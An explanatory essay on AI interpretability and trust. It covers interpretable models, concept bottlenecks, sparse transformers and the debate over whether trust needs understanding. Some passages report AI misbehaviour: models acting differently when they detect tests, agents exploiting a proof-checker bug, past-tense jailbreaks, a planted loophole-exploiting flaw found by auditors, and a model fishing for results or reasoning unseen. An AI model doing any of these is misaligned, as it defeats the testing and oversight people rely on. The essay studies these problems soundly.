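Rudin also gives a points system that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. A learning program again chose the conditions and the points.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
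| Five or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Prior arrests under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The published risks match a simple formula, where s is the total score:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − s))

A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, scores 2, a risk of 73%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, a risk of 27%. If two of the younger person's arrests turn out to belong to someone else with the same name, the score falls to 1 and the risk to 50%. A judge can also see that the table leaves out how serious the current charge is. The table may still be unfair, since arrests depend partly on where the police patrol, but a defence lawyer can see what to challenge.

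Rudin calls it a myth that more accurate models must be less interpretable. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them significantly improved the predictions.

Later evidence mostly supports her for tabular data, in which each column has a clear meaning. A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, so a user can plot the effect of age, for example, on its own. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed comparisons on 430 datasets and found that neither type of model was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more inputs, although this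 advantage narrowed over time. However, *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a neural network with a readable layer, and in the paper's own tests that network beat simple interpretable models on nearly every dataset. An organisation therefore has to try the simple model to find out whether it performs worse.

### Why language is harder

Rudin's claim is about data with meaningful inputs. A person's age means something by itself, but a single pixel or word often doesn't. Suppose an additive model rates film reviews by summing a score for each word, with "good" worth 1 and "bad" worth −1. To give "not good" a score of −1, the model must set "not" to −2. It then scores "not bad" at −3, although the phrase is mild praise.

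The model could add a separate term for each pair of words, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about five billion pairs, and meaning often depends on many words at once. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models in general lose accuracy when many inputs interact, and that decision trees perform worse than neural networks on very large datasets with poorly defined inputs.

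Interpretable systems are also harder to build for open-ended tasks. A designer can list the facts that matter for a bail decision, but not everything that matters for answering a customer's complaint or planning an experiment.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model creates meaningful inputs when the data lacks them. The network first estimates concepts that people have named, then uses only those estimates to reach its answer. A bird classifier might estimate from a photograph that the breast is red and the beak is hooked, then add up the evidence for each species. A user who sees that the beak is straight can correct that estimate and get a new answer.

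Concept bottleneck models often lose accuracy because their list of concepts leaves out something useful, according to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026). Labelling the training data also takes a lot of expert work. Language models can do the labelling instead, but *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that they introduce errors of their own.

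Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model with 8 billion parameters based on this idea. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain that the company built an automatic system to label over a trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts. A transformer reads the text, and a concept layer then splits the score of each possible next token into three parts:

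score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

The model forms the unlabelled concepts itself during training, and they outnumber the labelled ones three to one. Suppose the word "goal" gets 3 points from the concept "football", 1.5 from unlabelled concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. Removing "football" from this sum lowers the score by exactly 3, which makes "goal" about 20 times less likely relative to words that the concept doesn't affect. This explanation is necessarily accurate for the last step, because the model computes the score by adding these numbers.

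The concept layer accounted for 88% of the scores on average, and for 89% after the developers trained the model to follow instructions. These figures include the unlabelled concepts, so they overstate how much a person can read. The transformer below the concept layer is still opaque, so a user can see that "football" favoured "goal", but not why the model activated "football". Madsen and colleagues do not claim that the whole model is understandable.

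It is hard to determine how much ability a model loses by being built to be interpretable. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests before instruction training, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of tests, compared with 45.4% for five such models. However, the other base models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute and on different data. The fair comparison is with the same model without its concept layer, but Madsen and colleagues made that comparison only at smaller sizes.

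From those smaller models they conclude that the concept layer adds a small overhead that stays fixed as models grow. Its share of the parameters does shrink, from 89% in a model with 10 million to 4% in Steerling-8B. But their fitted curves for standard next-token models imply a minimum possible loss of 1.19 with the layer and 1.86 without it. The unpredictability of text sets that minimum, and adding a layer can't lower it by a third, so the curves are evidently a poor guide to much larger models.

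The researchers tried removing the remainder, which forced every prediction through the concepts. They kept the remainder because the model was noticeably less capable without it.

### Removing most of the connections

OpenAI researchers tried to make the inside of the transformer readable too. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest parameters in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one parameter in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit then had only a few connections, which discouraged the network from spreading a concept over many units.

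The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as ending a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. For each task, they removed every part of the model that the task didn't require. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit detects an opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention step copies this information to the end of the text.

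Another circuit determines whether a model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Nobody had seen this failure before, so the correct prediction is good evidence that the researchers understood the mechanism.

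These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary ones of the same ability, partly because AI chips gain little from scattered zeros. If the same multiple applied to GPT-6 Astra, training would take roughly 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI forecast that the largest feasible training run by 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ones. They hope to build one as capable as GPT-3 and look in it for mechanisms that ordinary models share. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark, the ordinary model's answer changed too, though this is an early result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still described it as a challenge to keep sparse models readable beyond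 tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

Some of the circuits may also be misleading. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then applied the same kind of pruning to a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 units and channels that was right over 95% of the time. Pruning can therefore create behaviour that the full model doesn't have. Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Drori also switched off the removed parts, whereas Gao's team held them at their average values, and this change may have made the problem worse.

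In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested one parameter at a time. A language model wrote a short rule for when each nonzero parameter matters, and the researchers checked the rule on new text. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero parameters passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero parameters in the sparse models still have no short description that holds up.

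A less demanding approach limits how many units are active and leaves their connections alone. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 units in each layer's main block to be active at a time. They measured readability by having an AI model describe what activates a unit, then use that description to predict which new passages would activate it. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed layers eight times as wide as the ordinary model's.

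Developers may not have to build interpretable models from scratch. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to remove many attention connections from a finished model without raising its pretraining loss. This makes circuits smaller, but according to the paper, they should not be treated as complete explanations.

### Does readability have to cost capability?

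People often assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability without measuring it. Rudin criticises a well-known chart from DARPA, the American military's research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart has no units on its axes and is not based on any data.

For language models there are now some measurements. With the total number of parameters fixed, Gao and colleagues found that setting more of them to zero made a model more readable and less capable. When they enlarged the model but kept the number of nonzero parameters the same, it improved in both respects. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to 35 small models:

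L = 1.696 / (M^0.038 × K^0.015)

L is the loss, M is the relative width of the layers and K is the number of active units. By this formula, cutting the active units from 64 to 8 requires layers only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss.

Larger models can therefore be more readable at a given level of ability. But the same extra compute could make an ordinary model more capable, so a company in a close race has a reason not to choose the readable one. The three research groups also measure different things: the size of a circuit, the accuracy of a description, and the share of a score that passes through concepts. Progress on one may not carry over to the others. The largest of these models, Steerling-8B, took 7.6 × 10²² FLOP to train, roughly 13,000 times less than the estimate for Astra. Nobody has measured how much compute or ability developers would give up for readability at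 anything like Astra's scale.

### Readable products from an opaque author

Hybrid systems give part of the work to an explicit program. Tracr, a tool from 2023, is an extreme case that converts a human-written program into the parameters of a transformer. The resulting transformer is fully understandable because it implements a known program. For the same reason, it can't do anything the programmer didn't already know how to program.

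Trinh and colleagues' olympiad geometry system divides the work more usefully. Its language model suggests extra points and lines, and a logic program makes all the deductions. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, the model might suggest marking the midpoint of the third side. The program can then show that the two halves have sides of the same lengths, so their angles match. Anyone can check that proof, but it doesn't explain why the network suggested the midpoint. The readable part made this system more capable because geometry has exact rules, which few areas of work have.

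An opaque model can also write an entire product, such as a program or a proof, for others to inspect. Rudin accepts opaque models as aids to discovery, and a language model could propose a points table like the one for re-arrest. The court would then use only the table, without needing to run or understand the model.

Proofs give stronger assurance, because a proof checker can confirm that every step follows from the rules. People still have to state the right theorem. Suppose a model writes a program to sort a list and proves that the output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that requirement, so the theorem must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. The checker can also have bugs, and AI agents have already exploited one.

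A program can also be too long to review. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 2,500 hours to read the 500,000-line program that AI translated in under two weeks. And many tasks can't be done by a short program. A model can answer a grieving customer tactfully, but nobody knows how to reduce tact to a points table, so the company has to use the opaque model itself.

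## Does trusting an AI system require understanding how it works?

A company that uses an opaque model to answer its customers relies on a system nobody can fully explain. People also rely on medicines whose workings are unknown, and on colleagues whose brains they can't inspect. Whether such trust is reasonable depends on the evidence for it. Researchers disagree about whether that evidence has to include an understanding of how the system works.

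### Warranted trust

Trust in an AI system is warranted when good evidence justifies relying on it. A polished screen or a fluent answer can make people feel confident without providing that evidence. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust as believing that a model will keep to a "contract" and accepting the risk that it won't. A contract is a specific behaviour, such as diagnosing correctly or not discriminating by race. The trust is warranted only if the model's real ability to keep the contract causes it.

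This definition suggests an experiment. Suppose a diagnostic program is right 90% of the time and doctors follow its advice in 80% of cases. Researchers then secretly replace it with a version that is right 60% of the time. If the doctors still follow 80% of the advice after using the new version for a while, their trust doesn't depend on how accurate the program is, so it was unwarranted even with the original version.

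Warranted trust can come from seeing how a model reasons or from seeing how well it performs. Similarly, a patient may trust a doctor for citing respected studies or for a long record of correct diagnoses. Seeing the reasoning helps only people who know what good reasoning in that field looks like, and a performance record is useful only if its cases resemble future ones. Jacovi and colleagues add that experts can judge a model on behalf of everyone else, so even if trust requires understanding, not every user needs to understand the model.

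### The argument that understanding is needed

Tests cover only a sample of situations. Suppose a model passes 3,000 safety tests in a row. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

which falls below 5% only when p is above about 0.001. The tests therefore can't rule out one failure in a thousand requests, or a thousand failures a day for a model that answers a million.

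Even that calculation holds only if the tests are a random sample of real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how people got past models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. It also notes that some error-prone models had scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can also differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that results in one format don't predict the size of the difference.

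A bigger problem is that some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports. If a model does this, passing 3,000 tests, or even 3 million, mainly shows how it behaves in tests. Amodei compares looking for deception in a model's outward behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but they aren't reliable. If researchers could read the model's internal activity, they would have evidence that doesn't depend on its outward behaviour.

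People may also be owed reasons for decisions that affect them. Suppose two patients need the last bed in intensive care, and a program ranks one above the other. Even if the program is usually right, the patient who loses the bed can't tell whether the ranking was based on the right factors, and so has nothing specific to dispute. *"Just" accuracy?* (2022) argues on these grounds that fair procedures for allocating medical resources require explainable AI. This objection concerns how people should treat each other, so more accurate predictions don't answer it.

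### The argument that proven reliability is enough

The main counterexample is medicine, where doctors prescribe lithium, paracetamol and the diabetes drug metformin although nobody fully understands how these drugs work. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. They identify the philosopher Alex London as the leading opponent of the requirement. London argues that medical knowledge of causes is patchy, so careful testing is often more trustworthy than the theory meant to explain the results.

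Theories can harm patients when doctors trust them too much. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

Insisting on explanations can also lead to deaths if the explainable model is less accurate. If 1,000 people in a screening programme have a disease, a model that detects 95% of cases finds 50 more than one that detects 90%. Some authors therefore call a general preference for interpretable medical AI a "lethal prejudice", though Rudin would dispute that interpretable models have to be less accurate. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against this charge. Blackman and Veerapen quote the reply that accurate predictions don't automatically make patients healthier, because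 doctors respond differently to a program's output than to their own judgement or a colleague's advice.

No person can check every step of a large model's computation. *Grounds for trust* (2019) calls a process opaque to a person who can't survey every step of its justification. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each one. At one operation a second, a person would need over 6,000 years to check a single token. Anyone who wants to understand such a model therefore has to trust a summary of its computation.

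In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) develops this position into a theory called computational reliabilism. Under this theory, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it tends to give true outputs. The evidence for reliability comes from outside the algorithm. It includes error rates on new data and other measures of technical performance, the expert knowledge that went into the design, and scrutiny by other people who debate the results and try to replicate them.

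Durán argues that accuracy alone is not enough to justify believing an AI system's output. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to label people as criminal or non-criminal, and it was right about 95% of the time. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had evidently found some pattern in the photographs. Durán still denies that anyone should believe its labels, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and no accepted knowledge connects it with the shape of a face.

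This verdict is surely right, but it depends partly on knowing what the network bases its answer on. Reliabilism therefore requires us to understand the task, the data and the design instead of the calculations. That may be manageable for a network that only sorts photographs, but nobody can list all the tasks of a general-purpose model, let alone say which information it should use for each.

### Do past results carry over?

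The two sides disagree mainly about whether good results so far predict good results under new conditions. Blackman and Veerapen quote critics of London's argument who say that a drug's effects usually carry over from a trial to ordinary practice, but that a model can fail in another hospital in the same city. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development but couldn't grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but Durán reports that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' best judgement.

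A small calculation shows how a test can miss this. Suppose a model fails on 1% of familiar cases and 20% of unfamiliar ones. If 1% of the test cases are unfamiliar, the measured failure rate is

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20% = 1.2%

If 30% of the cases in real use are unfamiliar, the failure rate rises to 6.7%, although the model hasn't changed.

Blackman and Veerapen reply that people can often anticipate such failures without explanations of individual outputs. A doctor can compare a patient with the people in the training data, as they might with the participants in a drug trial. They also point out that a wrong answer can come with a sensible-sounding explanation. They accept the case against letting black-box systems make medical decisions on their own, but not the case against doctors using them as one source of advice.

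An example from pneumonia care supports both sides. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The ratings matched the hospitals' records because doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Using the ratings to decide who could go home would have endangered these patients. The researchers instead chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct. A reliabilist could answer that the network had proved reliable only at predicting deaths under existing care, so nobody should have used it to change that care.

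That answer works if people can specify a system's job in advance. Human-level AI must by definition handle the full range of cognitive tasks, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Developers also keep replacing their models with more capable ones, and a new model may be able to cause harm and hide things in ways its predecessor couldn't. A drug, by contrast, stays the same after its trial and can't recognise that it is in one. The comparison with medicines is therefore convincing for narrow tools under stable conditions, but weak for a general system that acts on its own.

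Trust in people is a closer comparison, since employers also rely on staff without understanding how their brains work. But employers have long experience of how people behave, and employees can lose their jobs or reputations. Neither safeguard is easy to apply to a new kind of system.

### Do explanations help people rely on AI sensibly?

If understanding a model made trust in it better founded, people who could see how it worked should be better at judging when to follow it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple formula that used either two or eight facts about each flat. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions. All of them saw the same flats, and the two versions of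 the formula gave practically identical predictions.

People who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact formula followed theirs, although everyone would have done better on average by accepting the predictions. One invented flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. Surprisingly, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

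The extra detail probably distracted them from the odd layout. When the researchers added a note saying that the flat was unusual, the difference practically disappeared. In another experiment, people made their own estimates before seeing the formula, and those shown its workings corrected its mistakes better than people in the earlier experiments had. The participants were members of the public doing short online tasks, so professionals might do better. Still, making the formula simple enough to satisfy Rudin didn't automatically help people use it well.

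Language models also pose a problem because they can argue fluently for almost any answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. The last column shows people's average accuracy across the chatbot's correct and wrong answers.

| What people saw | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | People's accuracy |
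|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Accuracy was low because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree with the chatbot more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources made them agree more with correct answers and less with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a link. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent.

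Later experiments point in a similar direction. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people received a relevant fact and were told that the AI didn't have it. Showing them the AI's reasoning still raised their agreement with the AI from 77.3% to 81.7%. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust depended more on whether they agreed with a model's answer than on whether its reasoning was sound. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice about equally often with explanations (37.7%) and without them (40.0%).

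Showing people arguments for and against an AI's answer may help them spot wrong answers more than a one-sided explanation does. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 people to judge answers to science and mathematics problems that most of them couldn't solve. People who saw only the answers accepted 54% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw a one-sided explanation accepted 58%, and those who saw arguments for and against the answer accepted 47%. The result is promising but needs a larger trial, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers and chance alone could easily produce the drop from 54% to 47%.

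None of these experiments gave people a tested account of what happens inside a language model. The explanations were mostly arguments that an answer was correct, and they didn't show how the model had reached it. The results are good evidence against using plausible explanations to build trust, but they don't show that real understanding would be useless to an expert.

### Can auditors find a hidden problem?

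Specialists who examine a model before its release have more time and better tools than ordinary users. In an exercise that Amodei described in 2025, one group at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

This shows that investigators can uncover a hidden flaw and that reading a model's internal activity can help, but it doesn't show that reading it is necessary. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas a real audit may find nothing.

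How far a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how many flaws the audit would catch. Suppose that, before the audit, there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and that the audit detects 80% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 4.8%

If the audit detects only 20% of flaws, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw only to 16.7%. Exercises with planted flaws give only a rough idea of the detection rate. Better interpretability would be valuable even if auditors still couldn't fully explain the model, because each increase in the detection rate makes a clean audit stronger evidence.

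### Reading the model's written reasoning

A reasoning model's written steps are much easier to read than its internal activity. An investigator can check them for a mistaken assumption, a plan to cheat or a remark that the task may be a test, so they are a useful partial substitute for understanding the network.

However, the steps a model writes out are not a reliable record of its computation. Palod and colleagues cite evidence that these steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and that correct steps and correct answers are only loosely connected. Users of the leading commercial models usually see only a summary of the steps, which can distort the record further.

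In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the full reasoning accepted 75% of correct answers, compared with 60% among those who saw only the answer. Both groups accepted about 54% of wrong answers. Palod and colleagues call such reasoning persuasive but not informative. That seems slightly harsh, since people's overall accuracy rose from 54% to 60%, though the reasoning didn't help them catch errors.

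By late 2026, written reasoning was becoming a less reliable guide, partly because newer models could reason more without writing it down. An incriminating passage is still strong evidence of a problem, but a harmless-looking one is less reassuring than it used to be, so developers can't treat written reasoning as a lasting replacement for interpretability or testing.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act takes a middle position for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". According to the European Commission's summary of the article, the instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, robustness, limitations and risks, as well as human oversight,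 maintenance and record-keeping.

Much of this is the kind of evidence a reliabilist would want. The article doesn't require an account of what each parameter does, and it doesn't specify the appropriate type and degree of transparency. *Recital 72*, part of the Act's introductory text, goes further, stating that organisations should be able to understand how a high-risk system works. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but don't create duties by themselves, so it is unclear how much understanding regulators will require.

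They won't have to decide soon, because an amendment postponed the high-risk rules shortly before many of them were due to apply. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The transparency duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

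Other laws can require reasons more directly. Amodei gives the example of mortgage decisions, where lenders can't use opaque models because the law requires explanations. The EU's data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions, but scholars disagree about whether this gives people a right to an explanation.

### Does opacity stop anyone from building human-level AI?

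Opacity mainly makes it harder to justify using an AI system. Developers can make a model more capable without knowing how it works, and a system that matched an educated adult on every cognitive task would be human-level AI even if nobody could explain its answers.

How much users would need to understand an AI system depends on what they let it do. They need very little trust in an opaque model that suggests proofs to a reliable checker, and somewhat more in one that drafts letters for a person to read. To let a model run a power grid, or manage other AI systems for months without supervision, they would need evidence about how it behaves in situations that no test has covered. Testing and interpretability cannot yet supply enough of that evidence.

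Opacity can still slow development indirectly. Amodei notes that companies avoid AI in many financial and safety-critical settings because they can't set firm limits on its errors. That reduces the revenue available to pay for larger models. Opacity also matters when developers use AI to build AI, because they have to know whether to believe its results. In Epoch AI's test of automated research, Claude Fable 5 described its repeated training runs as fishing for better results. A model that did the same without writing it down would have been much harder to catch.
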